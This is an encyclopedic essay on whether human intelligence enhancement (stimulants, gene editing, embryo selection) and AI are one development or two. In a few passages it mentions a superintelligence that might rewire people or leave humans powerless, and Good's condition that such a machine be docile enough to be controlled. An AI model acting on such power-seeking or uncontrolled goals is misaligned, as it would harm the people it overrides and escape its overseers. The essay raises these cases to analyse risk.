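# Human enhancement and machine intelligence: one trajectory or two?

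## Two routes to greater intelligence, and what it means to call them one

Human enhancement and artificial intelligence (AI) are two ways of obtaining more intelligence than people have now. Human enhancement means raising the cognitive ability of a healthy person with drugs, genetics or devices that act on the brain. Some writers call it human intelligence amplification or intelligence augmentation. AI research builds machines that do intellectual work. Writers on the future have often treated the two as branches of a single development, the growth of intelligence past present human limits, and have moved freely from claims about one to claims about the other. If they are right, a forecast or policy for AI is also partly one for human enhancement; otherwise, people can judge each separately.

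### The terms

Psychologists usually measure human cognitive ability with IQ (intelligence quotient) tests. Test makers set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, at 15 points. About two people in three score within one SD of the average, between 85 and 115. Roughly one in 44 scores above 130, and one in 2,300 above 150. Here, "strong enhancement" means a gain of 30 to 50 points, which would make an average person very gifted. IQ scores only rank people against other people, so a score of 400 has no defined meaning and IQ is a poor measure of machine intelligence.

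Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence would be more capable still. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, an introduction from a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". MIRI concedes that "much" and "practically" are vague. The definition also doesn't specify what the intellect is made of, so a sufficiently altered brain would qualify as well as a computer would. This is one reason people came to see the two routes as one.

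Two technologies straddle the line. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both; MIRI counts the cochlear implant, which restores hearing, among the early successes. Whole brain emulation would run a detailed copy of a particular brain as software. Such a copy need not be any cleverer than the original, only faster. At a million times normal speed it would get through about eleven and a half days of thinking in a second. (MIRI puts it at 31 years, which is the figure for a speed-up of a billion.)

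Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. MIRI uses an older, roughly equivalent name, "Friendly AI", and illustrates the difficulty with a superintelligence programmed to maximise human happiness. It might be easier for the machine to rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build a world they would like to live in.

### From Ashby's amplifier to Vinge's two roads

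The phrase "intelligence amplifier" first referred to machines. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted answers to social and economic problems that he thought had outgrown human understanding. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) pointed out that tests found few people with IQs over 150 and none over 200, so waiting for a great mind to appear was hopeless. He compared this with the Romans' need for more power than human muscle could supply. They might have tried breeding stronger slaves, but the real advance came when engineers turned to steam. A workman of the 1950s supplied a tenth of a horsepower himself and controlled a thousand. Amplifying intelligence by the same ratio, ten thousand to one, would raise an IQ of 100 to a million. An IQ of a million has no meaning on the scale described above, but the comparison shows how little Ashby expected from improving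 the thinker.

Ashby's method rested on the claim that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from a set of possible ones. Candidates are easy to produce, since any random source will eventually emit every equation. Selecting among them is hard, but Ashby thought a person could amplify their power to select by working in two stages. Suppose a man chooses between two plumbers, which is a choice of one bit. His secretary then finds the chosen name among 50,000 in the telephone directory, a choice of 15.6 bits, so his small selection leads to a much larger one. In the same way, a designer could specify a few conditions, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed, and couple the economy to a machine that would keep disturbing it until those conditions held. Ashby's Homeostat, a device of four interacting boxes, did this on a small scale, drawing on about 300,000 random settings until its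 four needles came to rest at the centre.

TIME's *Science* column overstated the operator's role when it compared the proposed amplifier to the engine of a bulldozer, which multiplies the strength of the man at the controls. In Ashby's design, the man states the goal and then has nothing more to do, and his own intelligence does not change. Most people would now call such a machine AI. John McCarthy, who had just coined the term "artificial intelligence", co-edited *Automata Studies*, the volume in which the paper appeared.

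Four years later, *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed something between a tool and an independent machine, a partnership in which people would set goals, frame hypotheses and judge results while computers did the routine work in between. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs that he then understood at a glance. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate. If the finding held more widely, though, better assistance could speed up a great deal of intellectual work without any improvement to the brain.

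Licklider conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and asked only how long the human-computer partnership would last before then. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

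Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, applied Ashby's phrase to people. His group rejected it at first, because they hoped to match existing intelligence better to its problems, not to make anyone cleverer. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) then accepted the phrase on the condition that it describe a whole system of a trained person together with artifacts, language and methods of work. The person's native intelligence does not change. To show how much depends on the tools, the group made a pencil harder to use by tying it to a brick. Their writing was slower, larger and less precise, and Engelbart asked what sort of civilisation would have grown up if every pencil had been like that.

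In 1962, Engelbart thought it unlikely that intelligence was what limited a person's effectiveness, so on his account enhancement in the modern sense was hardly needed. He recommended taking the quickest gains first and using them to obtain the next ones, with computer programming as the first task to improve.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), meanwhile, the statistician I. J. Good imagined an autonomous machine that could far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that amounts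 to the alignment problem. Good nevertheless opened his paper by saying that human survival depended on building the machine early.

Good's machine would surpass human intelligence, but he held that its designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. He gave much of the paper to a theory of how groups of nerve cells store memory and meaning.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, again discussed both routes together. Vinge used "Singularity" for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which he thought existing ways of predicting the future would fail. He listed four ways to reach it: computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent, large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman,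 and biological improvement of the human intellect. He called the network and interface routes intelligence amplification, and thought this was very likely much easier than AI. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in people, so building on people ought to be simpler than first working out what they are and then constructing that from nothing. He wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

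Vinge judged amplification the easier route, but most of what he meant by it was software for teams, portable computers and the worldwide Internet, which, like Engelbart's approach, leave the brain as it is. Reading his judgement as a forecast about drugs or genes stretches it. His 2005 outline, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, still listed AI and intelligence amplification as alternative paths to one event. Bostrom later set out five routes to superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarises as AI, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations.

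### Four tests of a single trajectory

Two developments can lead to the same result and still be separate, since stopping one need not stop the other. They are separable if people can forecast, value and steer each one without first settling the same questions about the other. The answers to four questions show whether human enhancement and AI are separable in this sense.

1. Speed: does progress in one change how fast the other advances?
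2. Timing: do the two arrive in the same period?
3. Power: do they raise the same question about who should hold power, and why?
4. Control: can people slow or promote one without doing the same to the other?

A yes on speed, timing or power counts towards one trajectory. A yes on control counts towards two.

Progress on one route could speed up the other in several ways. Good expected knowledge of the brain to help the builders of machines. Vinge thought that results in AI would often be useful for intelligence amplification, and vice versa. MIRI suggests that brain-computer interfaces might hasten an intelligence explosion by producing people better able to solve the hard problems of AI. Ashby's view counts against this, since he insisted that quite average people could build his amplifier. The influence may also be unequal, as AI could transform genetics even if geneticists contributed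 almost nothing to AI. An effect that moved a date by only a few weeks would be too small to make anyone revise a forecast.

Whether two technologies arrive together is a separate question from whether one helps produce the other. They can arrive together because both depend on a third thing, without either helping the other. Vinge tied his first three routes to the steady improvement of computer hardware, and in another printing of the essay he added that the biological route also depends on it, indirectly. Better hardware might then bring all four at about the same time. One technology can also greatly speed up another and still arrive decades before it. How close together they must arrive to count as being in "the same period" depends on what the first does to the world before the second arrives. If Good was right about the intelligence explosion, a lead of a few years could determine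 everything that comes after.

The harder part of the question about power is why someone should hold it. If the cleverest should decide, that principle applies to both an enhanced person and a superintelligent machine, and anyone who rejects it for the machine must explain why it holds for the person. But if authority rests on something else, such as the consent of those governed or a share in human concerns, the two cases may differ. Enhancement mostly raises a question about some people's power over others. One of Vinge's reviewers warned him that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". With autonomous machines, it is unclear whether people would keep any power, and Vinge compared people's possible position to that of animals under human rule.

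Vinge was pessimistic about control. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an advantage in trade, war and even art that a law against it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. If that is true, and holds for enhancement as well, nobody can stop either one, but this would not show that they are linked, because in each case the pressure comes from competitors in the same field. A failure of control would link them only if a ban on one also restricted the other, perhaps because both use the same laboratories, chips or data, or if support for one also advanced the other. This test matters most to those who favour differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that they arrive in a safer order, because the policy is useless where the two cannot be told apart.

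The answers can differ. Nuclear power and nuclear weapons rest on the same physics of fission, and the plants that enrich uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs, so the two are closely linked on the question of speed. Yet the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons while affirming their right to nuclear power. About thirty countries run reactors, and nine have bombs. The separation is imperfect and requires inspectors, but governments have kept the two separate for half a century even though they share the same science.

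### Three positions

Most of the disagreement about how the two routes relate comes down to three positions.

- The routes converge in a merger, in which people join themselves to AI closely enough to share in its growth, as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of the implant company Neuralink have each proposed.
- The routes are separate, and AI will overtake enhancement before enhancement amounts to much.
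- The routes are separate, and enhancement should come first, so that more capable people face the problem of building AI safely, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued.

Merger depends most on timing, because human and machine intelligence must both be ready to join at the same time. MIRI quotes a forecast by Justin Rattner, then Intel's chief technology officer, that the two would merge by 2048. Such a forecast assumes that AI will not far surpass human intelligence before the technology to connect them is ready. Merger also assumes that the human part will keep some influence over the combination. Licklider gave people the task of setting the goals, but added "at least in the early years".

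For AI to overtake human enhancement, it only has to improve sufficiently faster. Good's argument gives a reason it would, since a machine that improves its own design doesn't have to wait for a new generation. *The Biointelligence Explosion* disputes that only machines can improve themselves this way. It predicts that later this century people will edit their own genes, first one at a time and eventually hundreds at a time, and use their improved minds to continue editing. But this process could still fall behind AI if each round of edits has to show its effects in a living body before the next can begin.

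The case for pursuing enhancement first depends most on these tests, because it needs three things to be true. It must be possible to promote enhancement, or slow AI, without speeding up or slowing down the other by the same amount. Enhancement must arrive early enough to matter. And enhanced people must do more to make AI safe than to speed it up. Showing that cleverer researchers accelerate AI would not establish this. Vinge began his essay hoping that amplification would prove clearly safer, but by the end he was sure only that it deserved consideration and might offer more options. He observed that people carry millions of years of evolved rivalry, and that a creature built from nothing might prove more benign than an enhanced descendant of "fang and talon".

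## Drugs and other changes to the adult brain

The case for enhancing people before anyone builds AGI depends on a method that is available soon, and a pill for adults would be the quickest to put to use. Many healthy people already take such pills. Between 10 and 20 per cent of students use drugs to help them pass exams, according to surveys cited in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025). The prescription drugs most likely to be used this way are methylphenidate (Ritalin) and dexamphetamine, which are stimulants prescribed for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil, which keeps people with narcolepsy awake.

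### How the drugs act

Nerve cells pass signals by releasing chemicals such as dopamine and norepinephrine, which transporter proteins then clear away. Methylphenidate blocks the dopamine transporter and, more weakly, the norepinephrine transporter, so both chemicals stay active for longer. Dexamphetamine does the same and also makes cells release more dopamine. Modafinil blocks the dopamine transporter only weakly and also changes the levels of several other chemicals. A larger dose is not always better. Many pharmacologists think performance rises with the levels of these chemicals up to a point and then falls. If so, a person who starts near the best level would gain little from the drug and might do worse.

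*Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) compared brain scans of 5,795 children aged 8 to 11, of whom 337 had taken a stimulant that morning. The scans measured how closely activity in different regions rose and fell together. The medicated children differed most from the others in regions linked to wakefulness and reward, and their scans looked much like those of children who slept longer. The attention networks, which researchers had long assumed stimulants strengthen, showed no significant difference, though the sample was large enough to detect a modest one. Because the children had not been randomly assigned to take stimulants, the study also compared scans of five healthy adults on and off methylphenidate, and found the same main changes. On this account, stimulants make people more awake and make dull tasks seem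 more worth doing, which can raise their scores without making them more intelligent.

### Trials in rested, healthy adults

Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 placebo-controlled studies of single doses in people who were not short of sleep. They measured each effect as the difference between average scores on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a moderate one.

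| Drug | Studies | Overall effect | 95% interval | Abilities with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.32 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), inhibitory control (0.27) |
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 | Updating of working memory (0.28) |
| Dexamphetamine | 10 | 0.21 | −0.06 to 0.47 | None |

If these were gains in general intelligence, which the tests do not establish, methylphenidate would add about three IQ points and modafinil about two while the dose lasted. Strong enhancement would require a gain at least ten times as large. The true effects may be smaller, because 22 papers lacked usable data and many of those reported no benefit. An earlier review, *Pills or Push-Ups?*, cites an effect of 1.4 for methylphenidate, but Roberts and colleagues found nothing close to that for any ability. Roberts and colleagues also conclude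 that dexamphetamine produces no improvement, but their figures do not show this. Its estimated effect equals methylphenidate's, and the results vary too much to settle whether it is real. According to *Enhancement stimulants*, a placebo-controlled trial of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, also found no effect on executive functions, memory or creativity, though the trial was too small to detect effects below medium size.

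Sambeth and colleagues tested whether gains on laboratory tests carry over to exams. They gave 75 students four short texts to study and examined them a day later. One group took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and a third took only placebos. Their average grades were 6.6, 7.0 and 6.4 out of 10, differences that could easily be due to chance. The trial provides some evidence against a large benefit, but with about 25 students in each group, it could have missed an effect as small as those in the table.

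Most laboratory tests are much simpler than real intellectual work, so Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) used the knapsack problem in *Not so smart?*. Participants see 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and must find the most valuable set that stays within a weight limit. Twelve items allow 4,096 combinations, too many to try in four minutes, so success depends on searching systematically. Forty people took methylphenidate, dexamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, one in each of four sessions at least a week apart. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which capsule was given in which session.

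The participants solved about half the problems, and the drugs did not significantly change that. On methylphenidate, they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem and moved items in or out of the knapsack six more times. Dexamphetamine had similar effects, while modafinil's were too small to distinguish from chance. Despite the extra effort, the average value of the knapsacks fell slightly. The gain in value per move also fell with all three drugs, partly because anyone who makes more moves and ends up with the same knapsack has gained less per move. But on the drugs, people's first full knapsack also had less in common with the best one, which suggests that they searched more at random from the start.

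People who gained more per move than average on placebo tended to gain less than average on each drug, while those below average on placebo tended to be above average on the drugs. The overall averages did not show this reversal. If the same thing happens outside the laboratory, these drugs would do least for the ablest researchers, the people advocates of enhancement most want to help.

### Tired people and rested people

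The benefits are clearer in people who are short of sleep. *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy*, a meta-analysis of trials in sleep-deprived military personnel, reports an effect size of 0.54 for caffeine on reasoning, learning and other complex tasks. The review *Sleep deprivation* describes an experiment in which 400 mg of modafinil reduced the decline in working memory after 36 hours awake, but warns that repeated doses may make people overconfident. Among the children Kay and colleagues studied, those on stimulants reacted faster whatever their condition, but otherwise did better only if they had ADHD or slept too little.

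In all these cases the drug brings people back towards their own normal performance. That can matter a great deal for a pilot on a night flight, and since about half of adults sleep too little, it might add up to a fair amount of useful work. But a rested person has no such deficit to remove, and taking more of the drug does not raise performance above normal.

There is less evidence on brain stimulation. Transcranial direct current stimulation passes a weak current through electrodes on the head, and hobbyists can buy or build the equipment. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment in which Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh (2013) stimulated two brain areas while people learned numerical material. Stimulating one area helped people learn the material but made their use of it less automatic afterward. Stimulating the other had the opposite effects. One experiment cannot show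 that every gain brings a matching loss, but trading one ability for another would not raise overall intelligence.

### Why evolution did not do it already

Evolution gives a general reason to expect such exchanges. The brain makes its own dopamine, so if slightly more of it made people cleverer and did no harm, a small mutation that raised the level would presumably have spread long ago. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who advocates enhancement as a way to reduce the danger from AGI, calls this principle "Algernon's law" in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. (In the story *Flowers for Algernon*, an operation makes a mouse and then a man brilliant, and both decline.) If evolution could have made a change to the brain and did not, the change does not on balance help people leave descendants. So if intelligence is useful in itself, anything that increases it must either do harm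 elsewhere or be something evolution could not have produced.

Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg had already set out the objection and the main replies to it in *The Wisdom of Nature*. One is that some drawbacks matter less than they used to. A brain that burns more energy endangers people who are short of food, but it barely burdens people who have plenty. Another is that people want different things from what evolution favours, and might accept having fewer children in return for greater intelligence. The last is that people can use things that evolution could not. Benson-Tilsen mentions metal, wires, radio and practically unlimited electric power, and the chance that someone will think of a better design. He adds that natural selection has limited strength, so some harmful mutations always remain, and that it may at some point have worked against higher intelligence.

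The objection is strongest against drugs that raise or lower a chemical the brain already regulates, because mutations could have had much the same effect. Even there, it doesn't establish how large the drawback must be, and an engineer who loses a night's sleep to caffeine may still think it was worth it. The objection is much weaker against correcting harmful mutations, because selection is already slowly removing them. That is one reason to look to genes for larger gains.

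### Editing genes in living brains

A great many genetic variants affect intelligence, most of them very slightly. Researchers can add up their effects in a polygenic score. In 2023 Denecke and Korpan proposed editing such variants in the brain cells of adults. The treatment would deliver a gene editor to neurons. This molecular tool alters DNA at a chosen place, and it would change variants associated with lower intelligence into ones associated with higher intelligence.

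Delivery is the hardest part. Each cell has its own copy of the DNA, so editing one neuron doesn't change its neighbours, and the treatment has to reach a large share of many billions of cells. The skull blocks access, and so does the blood-brain barrier, a lining of tightly joined cells that keeps most large molecules in the blood out of the brain. The immune system may attack whatever carries the editor. Editors also damage DNA, and the danger grows with the number of edits.

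Even perfect delivery would come too late to give the full benefit, because some of the relevant genes act only while the brain is developing. By adulthood, the childhood periods of rapid learning have also passed and some damage has built up. Allowing for this and for the cells that the editor misses, Benson-Tilsen puts an "optimistic ceiling" on the method at about 2 or 3 SD, or 30 to 45 IQ points. This is a guess, since he shows no calculation and no trial in people supports it. If it is right, the best case only just qualifies as strong enhancement.

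He lists other ideas that are at least as speculative. One is to find signalling molecules that would return an adult brain to something like a child's capacity for learning, though the connections that made such learning possible may be permanently lost. Another is to grow at least a hundred million neurons in a laboratory, roughly a thousandth of the number in a human brain, and transplant them. Nobody yet knows how to grow good neurons or get them to connect usefully.

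Benson-Tilsen expects any strong method for adults to take decades to develop unless someone funds it on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Geneticists can learn which variants matter by comparing people who already exist, but nobody has comparable data on treatments for adult brains. Each new treatment might take months or years to prepare, and the patient might then need a long time to develop new habits of thought before any improvement showed. The improvement would also be hard to measure, because people get better at IQ tests with practice. Animal tests can help show whether a treatment is safe but not whether it makes a person more intelligent. There is also little commercial demand for such treatments, except for a few illnesses.

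Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. A child whose parents chose or altered its genes will not do research for 20 years or more, so an adult treatment could be ready 15 years after the equivalent for embryos and still produce enhanced researchers first. Benson-Tilsen accepts this and says he would probably join a large enough adult project if one existed. But he thinks such a project is less likely to succeed, because he sees a clear path to altering embryos and none to greatly improving an adult. That seems fair on present evidence, since the trials so far give no sign of an adult treatment that could be scaled up.

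### Small gains across many people

Weak enhancement could still matter if enough people had it. If everyone's intelligence rose by 0.2 SD, or three points, the number of people with IQs above 150 would roughly double, because so many are just below that score. Strong enhancement would have a greater effect with far fewer users. If a random one per cent of people gained 3 SD, the number above 150 would rise nearly tenfold.

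There is no good reason to expect stimulants to produce that doubling, even though their measured effects are about the right size. The calculation assumes a gain in general intelligence that extends to the most intelligent people. Stimulants improve only a few abilities for a few hours, and they help tired or impaired people most. In the knapsack trial, they made the better performers less efficient.

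A more realistic hope is that many people would get slightly more done. If a drug made every researcher three per cent more productive, ten years of work would finish about three and a half months sooner. That would be well worth having, but it would hardly alter a forecast of AGI, and the best human thinkers would be about as capable as they are today. To rival AGI, people would need gains many times larger than any drug has produced. Most advocates of strong enhancement, including Benson-Tilsen, look to changes made before birth for gains of that size.

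## Genetic selection and editing

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already choose among their embryos by predicted intelligence. The clinic fertilises several eggs, a laboratory reads each embryo's DNA, and a company ranks the embryos by polygenic score. Any of them might have been the couple's child anyway, so the objection that evolution would already have made a useful change has little force here. Selection is only slightly better than choosing an embryo at random. Larger gains would require many rounds of selection or direct changes to the DNA, and nobody has yet used either to make a person more intelligent.

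### From DNA to a ranking

Both selection and editing start with a genome-wide association study. Researchers collect DNA and test scores from as many people as they can, often several hundred thousand. They look at about a million places where people commonly differ by a single letter of DNA. Each person carries zero, one or two copies of a given variant, and the researchers estimate how much the average test score changes with each extra copy. They adjust for age, sex and ancestry, because groups can differ in both DNA and schooling without one causing the other.

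A polygenic score adds up these estimates. If *b* is the estimated effect of a variant and *x* is the number of copies a person has, the score is *b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃* and so on through the list. People usually inherit neighbouring variants together, so the software adjusts the estimates to avoid counting the same effect several times.

Researchers then test the score on people outside the original study. They report R², the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains, which is the square of the correlation between the two. PsyPost's *How well can genetic scores predict IQ* describes a meta-analysis of nine samples that found a correlation of about 0.25, or an R² of about 6 per cent. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* cites a newer public score that explains over 12 per cent.

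Scoring an embryo requires only a few of its cells. Clinics have tested embryos for single harmful mutations and for missing or extra chromosomes for more than two decades, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*. Ranking embryos on complex traits became practical once laboratories could read variants across an embryo's genome accurately and cheaply.

### What the best of ten is worth

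The average gain from choosing the top embryo, compared with choosing one at random, is:

expected gain = (expected maximum of *n* normal draws) × 15 × √(R²/2)

Here *n* is the number of embryos. The largest of ten random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1 is 1.54 on average. The 15 converts SDs into IQ points. The formula divides R² by two because the variance among embryos from the same couple is only half the variance among unrelated people. The other half is between couples, so a couple can't select on it.

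If a couple has ten embryos and the score explains 12 per cent of the variance in IQ, the SD of predicted IQ among the embryos is 15 × √(0.12/2), or 3.67 points. The highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 SDs above the mean, so choosing that embryo gives an expected gain of about 5.7 points. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

| Embryos | Gain if R² = 5% | Gain if R² = 12% | Gain if R² = 50% |
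|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 9.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 11.9 | 24.3 |

Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain, and a better score raises the gain only in proportion to the square root of its R². Even selecting from a thousand embryos with a score far better than any now available would not produce the 30 points that count here as strong enhancement.

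Much of the apparent disagreement about embryo selection comes from estimates that use different columns of this table. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimated a gain of 11.5 points from selecting the best of ten embryos. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the genetic potential of siblings has an SD of 7.5 points and that the selector can see all of it, which amounts to an R² of 50 per cent. Their estimate therefore describes what selection might do once geneticists can read most of the relevant inheritance. Even so, they expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* used the total share of variance that common variants appeared to explain, about 33 per cent, and got an upper bound of 9 points.

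Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, asked instead what parents could gain from an existing polygenic score. They took the DNA of 919 young Greek men, paired them at random as if they were couples, and simulated the embryos each pair would have had. The score explained 4.3 per cent of the variance in the men's cognitive ability. The top-scoring embryo of ten gained about 3 IQ points on average, and the top-scoring embryo of five about 2.5. Five is the more realistic number, since a typical IVF cycle yields three to eight viable embryos. Not all of those lead to a birth, and a couple whose top-scoring embryo fails to implant has to use the next.

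A family also cannot count on the average gain. Karavani and colleagues calculated a more favourable case, in which the score explains 15 per cent of the variance and, together with what is known about the parents, captures everything that is heritable. A child selected from ten embryos of average parents would have an expected IQ of 106, with a 95 per cent range of 88 to 125. About one such child in four would score below the population average. The researchers checked this kind of uncertainty for height in 28 real families with almost ten grown children each. In most of them, the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest.

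### Testing the scores on siblings

These calculations assume that a score predicts differences between siblings as well as it does between strangers, which may not be true. Parents with more education tend to pass on certain variants and also to fill their homes with books, so a score based on a study of unrelated people attributes some of the effect of the books to the variants. Embryos from one couple would all grow up in the same home, so that part of the prediction doesn't help in choosing between them.

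Comparing siblings is a clean test of polygenic scores, because siblings inherit different variants from their parents almost entirely by chance. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* calls this the "Mendelian lottery". The best score for years of schooling explains about 15 per cent of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5 per cent among siblings, the historian Emily Merchant told UC Davis.

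For intelligence, the newest studies conflict. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) used 3,306 pairs of non-identical British twins followed from childhood to their mid-twenties. Differences within and between families contributed about equally to the scores' predictions, and the families' socioeconomic status largely accounted for the part between families. For height, almost all of the prediction remained within families, so the method itself does not make scores seem less predictive. If half the correlation is lost within families, the gain of 5.7 points falls to about 2.8.

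A commercial score has done much better. In 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large British health study, it had a correlation of 0.41 with a reasoning test when its developers compared people from different families, and 0.36 when they compared siblings. On those figures, the best of ten embryos would gain 6.6 points, or 5.8 after correcting for family background. The developers note that the test has only 13 questions and that people's scores change a good deal when they retake it. This random error weakens the test's correlation with DNA but does not affect a child's actual ability. After correcting for it and adding a smaller sample of American children, the developers put the sibling correlation at 0.45, which would make the gain about 7.3 points.

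The developers kept their algorithm secret, so outsiders cannot check how they built the score. All three reviewers at first asked for the details, and one strongly recommended rejecting the paper without them. The journal published it with a note that nobody can independently verify the share of variance it reports. The developers repeated their sibling analysis with a score built from published data, and again found that the score lost little of its predictive power. Lin and colleagues based their intelligence score on the same published study, so the undisclosed algorithm alone does not explain why the two teams disagree.

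The geneticist Sasha Gusev argues that no amount of new data will support the larger estimates. In The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, he uses a large study of siblings to estimate how much of the variance in IQ within families common variants could explain if researchers measured all their effects perfectly. He arrives at 14 per cent, which gives a gain of 6 IQ points from selecting the best of ten embryos. For comparison, when one person takes the same test twice, 30 days apart, the scores differ by 8 points on average.

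Gusev's ceiling is probably too low because the tests behind it contain measurement error. If those tests were as unreliable as UK Biobank's, the true figure would be about 23 per cent and the gain nearly 8 points. Rare variants, which the sibling study did not count, might add more. But his main conclusion holds with either figure. Selecting with current scores probably gains 3 to 7 points with ten embryos, and 2 to 6 with the usual five. That is more than any drug has achieved in a rested adult, and it lasts for life, but it falls far short of strong enhancement.

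Gusev also describes a stranger result from UK Biobank. Variants that raise a person's own score tended to be associated, when carried by the parents, with lower scores in the child, and the correlation between the two effects was −0.59. Gusev thinks some unknown bias is distorting the estimates, and he does not take the result as proof that the same variants help the people who carry them but hurt their children. If he is right, the bias may be distorting the scores as well.

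Another worry is that selecting for intelligence could also select for unwanted traits, since most variants affect several traits. The commercial score's developers checked for this using 20 psychological measures in American children. Children with higher scores had fewer symptoms of ADHD, fewer psychotic-like experiences and slightly fewer autistic traits. This is reassuring about small shifts within the normal range, at least for people of European descent. The score works less well in other groups, keeping about 66 per cent of its strength among African Americans and 59 per cent among East Asian Americans.

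### What parents can buy

Martschenko and Trejo (2026) name four companies that sell polygenic embryo selection: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus. Most of the testing concerns disease. In *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores*, for example, Cordogan, Starr and colleagues (2025) checked disease scores the way Lin and colleagues checked intelligence scores. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* points out that such checks matter especially to these companies because their whole business is comparing genomes from the same family.

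Denecke and Korpan's *How to Make Superbabies* says that another company, Heliospect, was the first to offer selection specifically for enhancement, and puts the likely gain at 3 to 7 IQ points. That agrees with the sibling results above. The market is still small. Herasight told a reader of its newsletter that it had served about 80 customers. It has since tried to remove one practical barrier with ImputePGTA, a method that it says lets clinics screen embryos without a laboratory that offers specialised genotyping.

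Most parents weigh an embryo's predicted IQ against its risk of disease rather than simply picking the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, as Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight discusses in the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ*. A couple who gave equal weight to intelligence and to an unrelated health score would keep, on each, about 71 per cent of the gain from selecting for it alone, so a gain of 5.7 IQ points would become 4.

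### Many generations in a dish

Embryo selection has a weak effect mainly because it happens only once. Cattle breeders also get only a small improvement from each generation, but they repeat the selection over many generations. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* credits Carl Shulman with first describing, in 2009, how to do this with human embryos without waiting for each generation to grow up. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) notes that Shulman worked on his later paper with Bostrom while he was a research fellow at MIRI, so the idea has been linked to the debate about AI almost from the beginning.

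A laboratory would create embryos from several couples, score them and take stem cells from the best. It would turn those stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine them to make new embryos, and repeat. If each round gained 5.7 points, six rounds would gain about 34. But later rounds would gain less as the embryos became more alike, and the laboratory would need enough unrelated founders to avoid inbreeding. The final child would still need some 20 years to grow up, but the earlier generations could pass in a fraction of that time.

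The missing step is making the eggs and sperm. Researchers have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but no one has done this with people. According to EA Forum, the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, puts the first human birth from such eggs or sperm in 2033. It also cites surveys in which 13 to 28 per cent of people approved of screening embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom thought opinion might change after a successful birth, as it did with IVF.

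Iterated meiotic selection would work without embryos. Meiosis is the cell division that makes eggs and sperm. It shuffles a cell's two sets of chromosomes and passes one set to each new cell. If scientists could trigger meiosis in cells that keep growing in a dish, they could score the resulting cells, fuse the best ones in pairs and repeat the process. The blogger Metacelsus proposed this in 2022, according to the reading list in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* (If Anyone Builds It). Benson-Tilsen guesses that it could raise the polygenic score by more than 10 standard deviations in a few months for about $100,000. Nobody has yet produced the cells it requires.

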